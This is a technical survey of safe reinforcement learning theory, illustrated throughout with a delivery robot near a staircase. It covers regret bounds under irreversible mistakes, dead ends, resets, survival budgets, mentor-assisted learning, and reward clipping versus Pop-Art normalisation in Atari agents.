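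The average loss falls slowly. Leaving out the logarithms, halving it takes $2^{n+2}$ times as many rounds when the input is a list of $n$ numbers, which is eight times as many for one number and 4,096 times as many for ten. The logarithms make this much worse. With $L$ and $\sigma$ equal to 1, the first term of the bound alone is 3.8 million for the robot's million rounds, while a robot that never leaves the loading bay has a regret of at most a million. The bound improves on doing nothing only after about half a billion rounds, or about $10^{394}$ if the input has ten numbers. With ten numbers, the ball also contains up to $10^{17}$ cubes, so in a million rounds almost every input inside the ball falls into a new cube, and the learner commits nearly every time.

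Smoothness is a strong assumption in a building with stairs. If $x$ were the robot's position instead of the depth of water, the reward might drop from 1 to −1,000 within one millimetre at the top step. $L$ would then be about 1,000, and the worst loss the algorithm permits would be about 13,800. The worst permitted loss also depends on the unit of measurement. If depth is measured in centimetres, the trusted region reaches 13.8 centimetres instead of 13.8 millimetres, and the worst permitted loss is ten times as large. The theorem holds in either unit because it only describes growth with $T$.

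Liaw and Plaut state further limits. The algorithm needs to know $L$ and $\sigma$, and the inputs must not drift over time. Errors in the model are irreparable only relative to the length of the run. A loss of a million deliveries ruins a run of a million rounds but hardly shows in a run of $10^{12}$. The model therefore doesn't capture the risk that the robot injures someone, since an injury is just as serious in a longer run.

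Their simulations illustrate the theory in one dimension, with runs of up to 500,000 rounds and ten random seeds. The inputs came either from a normal distribution with variance 5 or from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average distance from zero is infinite. The value of committing was either 1 for every input or $1 - |x|$. They compared the cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard optimistic algorithm for smooth rewards.

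When committing was always worth 1, both learning algorithms did well. With the reward $1-|x|$ and normal inputs, the optimistic algorithm still did well because extreme inputs almost never came up. With Cauchy inputs it did terribly, and the cautious algorithm was the only one of the four that learned where to commit without enormous losses. Among 500,000 Cauchy inputs, the most distant one is typically about 460,000 from the origin, so a single commitment on it would lose more than the roughly 140,000 that a learner with perfect knowledge would earn in the whole run.

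Liaw and Plaut present their simulations to give intuition, not as a rigorous test. They found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a fair comparison, and their one-dimensional experiment does not test the exponential dependence on dimension.

### Episodes that end only at the goal

Stochastic shortest path problems remove the limit on an episode's cost in a different way. Each step has a cost, and the episode lasts until the learner reaches a goal. Suppose the technician no longer comes after twenty steps, every step costs 1, and the episode ends when the robot hands over its parcel. The corridor route then costs 6, and waiting in the loading bay forever has an infinite cost.

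Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that the ordinary definition of regret fails here because a single policy that never reaches the goal has an infinite expected cost, which would make the total infinite. They therefore count the costs that the learner actually incurs, and they let it change its policy during an episode. Their algorithm plans optimistically and sets a limit on how many steps it follows the plan. In episode $k$, the limit is the number of steps after which the probability of not having reached the goal, under the optimistic model, is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the learner reaches the limit before the goal, it ignores costs and tries only to finish the episode quickly.

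The bounds grow with the expected cost of the best policy. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) write $B_\star$ for an upper limit on that cost from any state. They prove a regret bound of about $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$ and show that no learner can guarantee regret below order $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$.

Suppose the stairwell had a goods lift, and the robot needed 1,000 steps to get back up after a fall. The best route from the loading bay would still cost 6, but $B_\star$ would be about 1,000, because it must cover starting from the foot of the stairs. For a million episodes the lower bound is then 10 million, ignoring constants. This is the same figure as for a bounded total reward after rescaling for a fall that costs 1,000 deliveries, with the expected cost of getting back in place of the cost of a fall.

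Some proofs explicitly reintroduce a bound. *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2021) divides the learner's experience into blocks of fixed length and adds a final cost of $8B_\star$ if a block does not end at the goal. A policy whose cost exceeds $8B_\star$ at most half the time must then reach the goal at least half the time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Linear Mixture Stochastic Shortest Path* (2024) assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on $B_\star$. The lower bound in that setting also grows in proportion to $B_\star$.

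Adding a constant to every reward fails too, because episodes differ in length. A single step with a cost of 0.4 is worse than three steps with a cost of 0.1 each. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step brings the totals to 0.5 and 0.6, which reverses the order. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that an offset of any size changes the best policy on some task. This limitation matters when waiting has zero cost, because a robot could then wait forever without penalty. Cohen and colleagues handle this case by raising every cost to at least a small minimum, 0.001 for the robot's million episodes, which keeps the distortion small.

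All of these theorems assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Without the lift and the technician, the robot's staircase violates this assumption. The episode never ends after the first slip, so the regret is infinite.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give a robot in a building with staircases as an example of a problem with dead ends, which the standard model leaves out. To find the dead ends, a planner can ignore costs and compute the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) does this by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. The computation requires the transition probabilities, which a learner does not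 know.

Kolobov and colleagues also assume known probabilities, and they propose models for three situations. In the mildest, the dead ends are avoidable from the starting state, as they are for a robot that takes the corridor. The usual planning method updates the cost of every state until the costs stop changing, so it never finishes, because the cost of a dead end keeps growing. A search that starts from optimistic estimates and looks only at states its current plan might visit does finish, because the plan stops passing near the dead ends as their estimated costs rise.

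If the dead ends are unavoidable, the planner can put a finite penalty on them. But if the penalty applies only on arrival at a dead end, a state from which the goal is still reachable can be rated worse than a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 1,000, and the only action in some state costs 10.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of that state is 10.01 + 990 = 1,000.01. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by taking the penalty, which again limits the expected cost of every state to at most 1,000.

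Kolobov and colleagues' last model is for losses that nobody would put a price on, such as a death on Mount Everest. If every route has some chance of a fatal accident, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. They rank policies by their chance of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. A crossing with a 21 per cent chance of a slip therefore ranks above one with a 50 per cent chance. A high enough finite penalty gives the same best policy as this rule.

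Under this rule, waiting in the loading bay forever is as bad for the robot as driving straight down the stairs, because neither has any chance of ending in a delivery. A goal-based model has no safe way to do nothing unless somebody adds one.

Tarbouriech and colleagues prove a regret bound with dead ends for a learner that does not know the transition probabilities. They add the assumptions that the starting state is not a dead end, that the learner knows an upper limit $J$ on the best policy's expected cost from the start, and that from any state it can take a reset action that ends the episode and adds a cost of $J$. The bound is the same as without dead ends, except that $J$ replaces the longest expected time to the goal, which a dead end makes infinite.

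In effect, the robot can again call a technician, for a fixed fee. If the fee is 1,000, the algorithm lets an attempt run for about 4,200 steps in the first episode before it calls for help, and for about 46,000 steps in the millionth. For a robot at the foot of the stairs, all of those steps add to the loss. The regret bound for a million episodes is about 6.8 billion, ignoring constants and a logarithm, whereas a robot that pays the fee at once in every episode would lose one billion. The bound falls below the loss from always paying at once only after about 60 million episodes. Tarbouriech and colleagues leave open whether a learner can manage without knowing $J$.

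### What takes the place of the cap

In each of these results, something still limits the expected loss from a single mistake. The table gives the limit for the robot, assuming a recovery time or reset fee of 1,000 where one applies.

| Setting | Limit on the expected loss from one mistake | For the robot | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded total reward | 1 | 1 delivery | the reward scale and a reset |
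| Shortest path, goal reachable from everywhere | $B_\star$, if the learner takes the best way back | about 1,000 steps | reachability |
| Shortest path with dead ends | $J$, plus the steps before the reset | about 5,200 steps in the first episode | a reset at a known price |
| Committing or abstaining | about $L \ln T$ | 13.8 deliveries in a million rounds | a safe default action and smoothness |

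Neither of the two assumptions in the last row is enough without the other. Without smoothness, the robot can't infer anything about a slightly wetter floor from its experience on a damp one, and any untried depth could be ruinous. Without a safe default, knowing that a crossing is dangerous does not help, because the robot still has to do something. Liaw and Plaut observe that most other work with a safe default action assumes a limit on the harm from any single step and a known margin by which the default satisfies the safety requirement. That margin lets the learner take risks with a known small probability.

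They also describe the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which no guarantee is possible. A learner has two actions, one with an unbounded positive reward and the other with an unbounded negative one, and it can only guess which is which. Someone could warn it, and several researchers study learners that may ask a mentor for help.

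## Proofs where harm carries over into later episodes

So far, a technician has repaired the robot after every episode. Now suppose the technician can only carry it back to the loading bay, and a robot that has fallen down the stairs can never hold a parcel again. The state must now include whether the robot is broken as well as where it is. For simplicity, let a delivery to the mailroom again earn a reward of 1, so an intact robot can earn 1 in every episode.

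If the robot falls in the first of 1,000 episodes, it delivers nothing in any of them, while a robot that never fell would have earned 1,000. The fallen robot's regret is only 1, because regret compares it in each episode with the best policy from the same start state. That policy would have earned 1 in the first episode but nothing in the later ones, which start with the robot already broken.

### The loss that regret leaves out

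Let $s_1$ be the undamaged start state. The loss against a robot that stays intact splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\bigr)=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*(s_k)-V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\bigr)}_{\text{ordinary regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_k)\bigr)}_{\text{value lost through earlier damage}}.$$

In the example, the ordinary regret is 1 and the damage term is 999. The horizon-free theorems bound only the ordinary regret. A bound that holds for every sequence of start states still holds when damage carries over, but the damage term can grow by almost 1 per episode.

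A fall does less harm in total if the damage heals. If the harm shrinks by 1 per cent per episode, the robot loses 1 delivery, then 0.99, then about 0.98, and the total over 1,000 episodes is about 100. The owner can treat such a fall as an immediate loss of 100 deliveries. But the rescaled benchmark for a loss of that size is about a million over a million episodes, which is everything the robot could earn.

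Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the general pattern as defining regret relative to prior errors. Their example is a version of the Heaven or Hell problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Under this definition, a learner that picks the wrong action still counts as successful, because all actions are equally good once it is in Hell.

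The alternative is a comparator that follows its own path from the beginning. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same problem to show why theorists hesitate to adopt this comparator. One action leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the two environments differ in which action leads to Heaven. Either action gives a regret of $m$ after $m$ steps in one environment, and tossing a coin gives an average regret of $m/2$ in both. No learner has sublinear regret in both, so theorists need either a weaker comparator or an extra assumption.

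Leike proves a result for Thompson sampling with the weaker comparator, the best policy from the learner's own current situation. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one environment at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. If the true environment is on a countable list of candidates, the learner's expected shortfall against the comparator tends to zero. This holds even in environments with traps, because a learner stuck in a trap has no shortfall.

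### Merging episodes into blocks

The episodic theorems can cover harm that carries over for a limited time. Suppose a technician repairs the robot after every $m$ episodes. The learner can treat the $m$ episodes between visits as a single episode of $mH$ steps that starts with an intact robot. The loss from a fall at the start of this longer episode then includes every delivery the robot misses before the next visit, up to $m$ of them.

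There are $K/m$ blocks, each with a total reward of at most $m$, so the rescaled bandit benchmark is

$$m\sqrt{S'A\cdot\frac{K}{m}}=\sqrt{m\,S'A\,K}.$$

Merging 100 episodes into one block gives 2,000 steps. By the horizon-free theorems, this length alone increases the bound by at most a logarithmic factor. Under Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 conjecture, the bound would contain a further factor of $\sqrt{mH}$.

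$S'$ is the number of states in the merged task, which is larger than $S$. Recording whether the robot is broken doubles its 10 states to 20. The state may also need a step counter, because the technician carries the robot back to the loading bay after every twentieth step. The counter would raise the total to 400 states and put a factor of $H$ back under the square root. A proof that used the technician's known timetable might avoid the extra factor.

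For a million episodes, the benchmark grows as repairs become rarer:

| Repair after every | Number of blocks | Bound with 20 states | Bound with 400 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| episode | 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 63,000 |
| 10 episodes | 100,000 | 45,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 episodes | 10,000 | 141,000 | 632,000 |
| 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 447,000 | 2 million |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 1 | 14 million | 63 million |

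The robot cannot lose more than a million deliveries, so the bound is trivial once $m$ exceeds $K/(S'A)$. This threshold is 5,000 episodes with 20 states and 250 episodes with 400. With a single block, $m=K$ and the bound is $K\sqrt{S'A}$, which exceeds $K$ whenever the learner has a choice to make. Even when the bound is below a million, it permits large losses. With repairs every 100 episodes and 20 states, it allows a loss of 141,000 deliveries, which is equivalent to the robot breaking at the start of about 1,400 blocks.

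The burn-in term makes the problem worse. For the MVP algorithm, it becomes $mS'^2A$, which is 400,000 with 20 states and repairs every 100 episodes. With 400 states, it is 1.6 million even if the technician repairs the robot after every episode, so the theorem then gives no guarantee.

### Environments that allow recovery

If no technician comes, the learner can have sublinear regret against an undamaged comparator only if the environment itself lets it recover. Leike calls an environment recoverable if early mistakes eventually stop mattering. More precisely, if one learner follows the worst policy up to step $t$, another follows the best, and both act optimally from then on, the difference between their expected future rewards must shrink to zero as $t$ grows. Leike reports that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in such environments, even against a comparator that follows its own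 path.

A robot that heals by 1 per cent per episode meets this condition only if the learner takes an ever longer future into account as $t$ grows. Otherwise, the loss of about 100 deliveries from a fall just before step $t$ does not shrink towards zero as a share of the future reward.

Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, uses a simpler definition, in which an MDP is recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. This allows irreversible actions that do no harm, such as stirring cream into coffee. The healing robot is recoverable because its average always returns to one delivery per episode. A robot that heals by one millionth per episode is also recoverable, but it would lose about 632,000 deliveries if it fell at the start of a million episodes. Recoverability ensures that a loss is finite in the long run but does not limit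 its size.

### Learning with few resets

Some researchers keep the technician but try to call as seldom as possible. In Nguyen and Cheng (2023), *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, each episode starts where the previous one ended, unless the learner entered a reset state, in which a person would have to step in. In that case the episode yields no more reward, and the next one starts from a state drawn from an unknown distribution. The learner does not know in advance which states are reset states.

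Nguyen and Cheng want both the number of resets and the regret against the best policy that never needs a reset to grow sublinearly. Their regret starts both policies from the learner's own start states, so here too the comparator starts with any damage the learner has caused. They consider this acceptable because the reset states include every bad state that the learner cannot leave, which prevents it from achieving low regret by getting stuck in one. The argument depends on that list being complete. If a collision leaves the robot at half speed and nobody regards this as a reason to intervene, the comparator also starts the next episode at half speed, and neither total includes the loss.

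Nguyen and Cheng's method is a game between two players. One player looks for a policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for resets, and the other adjusts the penalty according to how often resets happen from each start state. Sublinear regret in this game implies that the performance regret and the total number of resets are both sublinear. Earlier proofs of this kind usually assume that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. Here the constraint is zero resets, and no policy can have fewer, so Nguyen and Cheng had to do without that assumption.

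For a task with finitely many states and rewards of up to 1 per step, their bound on each total is about $\sqrt{S^3A^3H^4K}$. For the robot's million episodes this is 400 million, although at most a million resets can occur, one per episode. The bound on resets falls below the number of episodes only after about 160 billion episodes.

Nguyen and Cheng assume that from every start state that can occur, some policy avoids a reset. They also show that assuming this only for the first start state is not enough. Suppose that nine of the ten actions in the loading bay lead down the stairs, and that the technician then always sets the robot down on a ledge from which every action leads down again. A learner that knows nothing about the building falls in the first episode with probability 0.9 and, if it does, in every later one. Over a million episodes it therefore has about 900,000 resets on average,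 and this average grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever the algorithm.

Dai treats the reset as an action that the learner can choose at any time. It brings no reward and always leads back to the same initial state. Each use counts as a cost, separately from the reward, so the owner does not have to set a penalty for resetting, unlike in the shortest-path theorem with dead ends. Dai assumes that the best policy from the initial state does not need resets, since the finished robot will have to work without them.

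Dai's Reset-UCRL adapts an existing optimistic algorithm to this setting by telling it in advance exactly what a reset does. Without that knowledge, an optimistic learner resets partly to find out what happens. Dai compared Reset-UCRL with two standard versions in one small simulated task. All three reset less often over time, but Reset-UCRL earned more with fewer resets and never reset while it was in the best part of the environment. Dai calls these results preliminary. They come from typical runs with a shared random seed, and Dai proves no regret bound for the algorithm. Dai also suspects that regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of separate regions that a learner can enter but not leave, because each action of a bandit could be replaced with such a region.

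### Budgets that can run out

A repair fund may also be limited. In a survival bandit, each reward adds to or subtracts from a budget, and play ends for good when the budget reaches zero. A loss therefore carries over by reducing how much more the learner can lose before play ends.

Suppose the robot has a fund of 10 units and two routes. One route gains a unit with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, and the other has these probabilities reversed. A robot that knows the better route and always takes it gains 0.2 units per episode on average. It still goes bankrupt at some point with probability $(0.4/0.6)^{10}$, or about 1.7 per cent. Taking the worse route once at the start, and the better one from then on, raises this probability by a sixth.

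In one of the two possible worlds, a learner that cannot tell the routes apart takes the worse one first with probability at least one half. Its probability of ruin in that world is therefore at least about 0.14 percentage points higher than the informed robot's, even if it makes no further mistake. A bankrupt robot misses out on 0.2 units in every remaining episode. The regret is about 290 units after a million episodes and 29,000 after a hundred million, so it grows in proportion to $K$. Regret also grows linearly with any other fixed fund, though the slope falls by a third for each additional unit in the fund.

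A fund that grows with the logarithm of the run length can prevent this. With 35 units, the informed robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going bankrupt, and the expected loss from a wrong first choice over a million episodes is far below one unit. The learner will make more than one mistake, so it needs a somewhat larger fund.

If deliveries do not refill the fund, the number of repairs it covers can determine whether the robot learns the route. On the hard chain through nine places, a careful robot ruins about 40 episodes on average, and never more than 81, before it knows the route. If the fund covers ten repairs, the robot has about a one in 11,000 chance of finding the route in time, and otherwise it loses almost the whole run. If the fund covers 81 repairs, the robot can always learn the route, and its regret is at most 81.

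Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, combine a hard budget with a comparator that runs on its own history. They study language-model agents that learn by keeping notes on earlier tasks while the model stays fixed. Each comparator is a complete procedure that starts from the same initial conditions and carries forward the results of its own actions and memory. It must stay within the budget after every task with certainty, not just on average.

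Their regret bound is a sum of several terms, one of which covers the disruption at each boundary between runs, where a run is a stretch of tasks under one policy. If runs have at most $b$ tasks and each boundary adds $h$ to the bound, this term is about $hT/b$ for $T$ tasks. With $h=1$ and $b=100$, it is always 1 per cent of the number of tasks, or 10,000 for a million tasks. As Li and colleagues point out, a fixed limit on run length therefore does not by itself give sublinear regret. Longer runs lower this term but raise the one for noisy feedback, which grows roughly like $\sqrt{bT}$. The two terms balance at $b=T^{1/3}$, which is 100 for a million tasks, and both are then of order $T^{2/3}$.

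If one bad run did permanent damage, the charge at each boundary would have to cover everything that follows, and the bound would exceed $T$. Li and colleagues have checked all thirteen of their results with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the regret bound follows from their conditions. Anyone who applies the bound still has to show that their agent meets those conditions.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

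A learner with no way back and no sufficient fund needs information from a source other than its own accidents. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. In the office building, the mentor could be a caretaker who knows about the wet floor.

In each of $T$ rounds, the learner observes an input $x_t$, such as the wetness of the landing on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses an action $y_t$ or does what the mentor shows it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving the entire run is the product of these payoffs, and the regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's:

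$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to tend to zero as $T$ grows, while the learner asks about a smaller and smaller share of the rounds.

Sublinear regret, the usual goal, is far too weak here. Suppose the caretaker is always safe and the robot's added risk over $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds sums to $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$. The average risk is 0.001 per round, but the probability of surviving all the rounds is about $e^{-1000}$. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving, the robot has to keep its average risk to about one in a hundred million per round.

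The learner never observes the payoffs, since people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. To use the mentor's advice in situations it has not asked about, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In situation $x$, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$.

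This condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose every slip is a catastrophe, the corridor is perfectly safe, and the caretaker crosses the landing when its wetness is at most 0.4 and otherwise takes the corridor. The condition then allows crossing at 0.401 to add a risk of at most about $0.001L$, so the risk must rise gradually from zero at the point where the caretaker changes routes. If the caretaker keeps crossing until the risk of a slip is 21 per cent, no value of $L$ satisfies the condition.

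### Why a few questions are not always enough

Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that, even with local generalization, any learner whose number of questions to the mentor grows sublinearly has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the learner almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor is certain to. This holds even if the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed and the learner knows all of them in advance.

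The proof divides the range of wetness into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because the two actions are equally safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about any other.

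With a million rounds, $L=1$ and 10,000 sections, a robot that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unknown and guesses wrongly in about half of them. It takes a wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, and each one adds a risk of one in 40,000 on average. These risks add up to about 11, so the robot survives with a probability of roughly one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the limit on how fast risk may change keeps the harm from each error so small that the robot would survive about 88 per cent of the time.

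Such a mentor's rule can be arbitrarily irregular. Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "cross if the floor is drier than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them crosses the wetter of two floors and avoids the drier one. The irregular rules with 10,000 sections have a VC dimension of 10,000. If the class has only a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that the inputs never concentrate too heavily on a few values. An opponent can choose the inputs freely if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for threshold rules.

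Their algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. In other rounds it draws a policy according to the weights and follows it only if the mentor has already recommended the same action for a similar input. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

Suppose there are a million rounds and each input is a single number. The robot asks the caretaker in a random tenth of the rounds and whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class, the random questions limit the robot's departures from the caretaker's choice to about 100. The distance check limits the risk added by each departure to at most $0.0001L$, so with $L=1$ the total is about 0.01. For inputs made up of $n$ numbers, the regret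 shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. With ten numbers and a million rounds, that factor is only 0.52, and the robot asks about 720,000 questions.

### One long run without resets

A robot that never leaves the loading bay avoids every catastrophe, but it delivers nothing. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore ended with the open question of whether a learner can earn nearly as much reward as possible in a single attempt, while asking a mentor few questions, when some actions are irreversible. The 2025 paper gives an algorithm that earns nearly as much as the mentor.

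The learner now acts in an MDP for $T$ steps without resets. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, where each follows its own path from the same initial state. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$, because the learner's mistake no longer lowers the mentor's reward.

The proof adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor's actions would have earned in the learner's states. This splits the regret into a part for worse states and a part for worse actions in the same states, much like the damage term and the ordinary regret above. For the states, local generalization must also hold for the transition probabilities. Copying the mentor's action from a similar state may change the distribution of the next state only slightly. If the learner's errors add up to a total probability $\delta$ of leaving the mentor's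 path, the loss is at most about $\delta T$, because no error can lose more than the whole run. Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove the bound

$$\mathrm{Regret}\le (T+1)\times\text{(total irreversible risk added by the learner)}.$$

A learner whose total added risk tends to zero therefore has sublinear regret. The algorithm closely resembles the earlier one, and its regret and number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

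Suppose each episode is one step in which the robot chooses a route, and the state is the wetness of the floor. Over a million steps, the robot asks about 32,000 questions at random and up to about 2,000 more when a situation is unfamiliar. Its total added risk is about 0.03 and its regret is about 32,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Even for a simple threshold rule, the logarithmic factor raises the regret to about 470,000, nearly half the reward the robot could collect.

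Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many steps if the state is a single number and about four million times as many if it is ten numbers. The authors call the bounds barely sublinear for large $n$ and consider the algorithm unready for practical use, partly because it has to compute a large list of representative policies.

According to Plaut and colleagues (2025), only two earlier papers had used outside help to bound regret on reward in environments of this kind, one by Maillard and co-authors and one by Kosoy, both from 2019. Both assume finitely many states, so a learner can eventually ask about every one, and their bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. Kosoy's learner can outperform its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner only with the mentor, so their theorem allows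 a robot to fall down the stairs about as often as the caretaker it learns from.

### If nobody answers

The theorems assume that a mentor answers every question before the learner has to act. If the caretaker misses 1 per cent of the calls, about 20 of the roughly 2,000 questions about unfamiliar situations go unanswered. In these rounds the robot has no similar case to rely on, so nothing limits the risk of a guess, and a single bad guess can exceed the total risk of 0.03 that the proof allows for the whole run.

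A robot in a loading bay can safely wait until somebody answers, and the same safe default makes it possible to abstain without a mentor. A self-driving car at speed may have no safe default. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

The learner must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. It does not need to know $L$, but it needs exact distances between situations, measured so that nearby situations carry similar risks. As with Liaw and Plaut's smoothness condition, physical distance in the building would be a poor measure near the stairs. Plaut and colleagues (2025) compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

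They name cautious learning without a mentor as a goal for future work. One possibility is to learn from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful with food after food poisoning. The robot could likewise learn from a skid on the landing, but their model does not include such warnings, because the learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers.

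## Experiments and incident records

The learners in the theorems keep a separate count for every state and action, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs never loses the record of it. Agents that play video games or write software meet far too many states for such a table, so engineers train neural networks instead. These networks learn badly when the numbers they must predict are very large or very small. Engineers therefore began limiting rewards for a separate, practical reason, which was to keep training stable.

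### Clipped rewards in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced an agent that learned seven Atari 2600 games. Among the 57 Atari games in the usual test set, the highest possible return ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Larger network errors cause larger training updates, so a setting that suits one game can ruin learning in another. During training, the 2013 agent therefore received 1 for every positive reward and −1 for every negative one. The researchers still reported the real game scores and warned that the agent could not distinguish between rewards of different sizes.

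The 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This limits the reward at each step, but a long game can still return thousands. Clipping can also reverse the ranking of policies, which cannot happen when theorists divide every reward by the same number so that the total is at most 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can give 1,600 points, but the clipped agent receives 1 for it, the same as for a pellet. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that such an agent maximises how often it is rewarded, not how much.

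Clipping the penalty for a fall changes the delivery robot's best policy in the five-step version of its task, where the mailroom is out of reach. With a slip probability of 21 per cent and a fall penalty equal to 1,000 deliveries, crossing the landing has an expected return of 0.79 − 210, or about −209. The best policy is to wait, which gives a return of 0. Clipping reduces the fall penalty to 1, so the expected return of crossing becomes 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. A robot that maximises the clipped reward crosses every time and falls about 210,000 times in a million episodes.

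Discounting adds a second limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues' agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for about a third of its size. If no reward can exceed 1, all future rewards together are worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that ends its game early therefore loses at most about 100 in discounted reward, however long it could have played.

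Researchers still clip rewards because it works well on these games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this success to the games' design, in which players who collect many rewards of any size tend to score highly. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (March 2026) clipped rewards in training and reported raw scores.

### Removing the clip

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method they called Pop-Art. It keeps a running average $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values $Y$ that the network should predict, and trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of $Y$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay exactly the same. Without that correction, one unusual reward would shift the predictions for every other situation.

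If each new value enters the running averages with weight $\beta$, the training value always satisfies

$$\left|\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 0.0001$, the limit is about 100, and it holds for any $Y$. Unlike the confidence bonuses in the regret proofs, Pop-Art does not require the largest loss to be known in advance. But it adapts only after the loss has happened, and it then rescales all the other returns too. Suppose the robot's returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 before its first fall, which brings a loss of 1,000. This one loss raises $\sigma$ to about 10. The difference of 0.2 between a front-desk delivery and a mailroom delivery then shrinks from 0.4 standard deviations to 0.02, so it has little effect on the network's training until the running averages recover.

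A test on artificial data isolated the effect of rare large values. The network had to predict whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a small step size, but the network then hardly improved between the large values. Normalising the targets without correcting the last layer sped up learning but left high errors after each large value. Pop-Art, which includes the correction, performed much better than both.

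Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, the agent scored at least as well as the clipped one in 32 games. The median difference was +0.4 per cent and the mean +34 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player 100. The averages hide large changes in individual games:

| Game | What changed without clipping |
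|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | The agent hunts ghosts and scores higher |
| Centipede, Gopher | Dramatic gains |
| Frostbite | From below half of human performance to nearly human |
| Time Pilot | The agent goes straight for the mothership and scores lower in the long run |
| Video Pinball, Star Gunner | Substantial losses |

In Time Pilot, shooting the mothership earns many points and moves the player to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignores it and shoots at whatever moves, which is safer and earns more over a full game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to discounting, because their agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Training an agent on the true rewards can therefore make it take more risks, if the resulting losses come further in the future than it looks.

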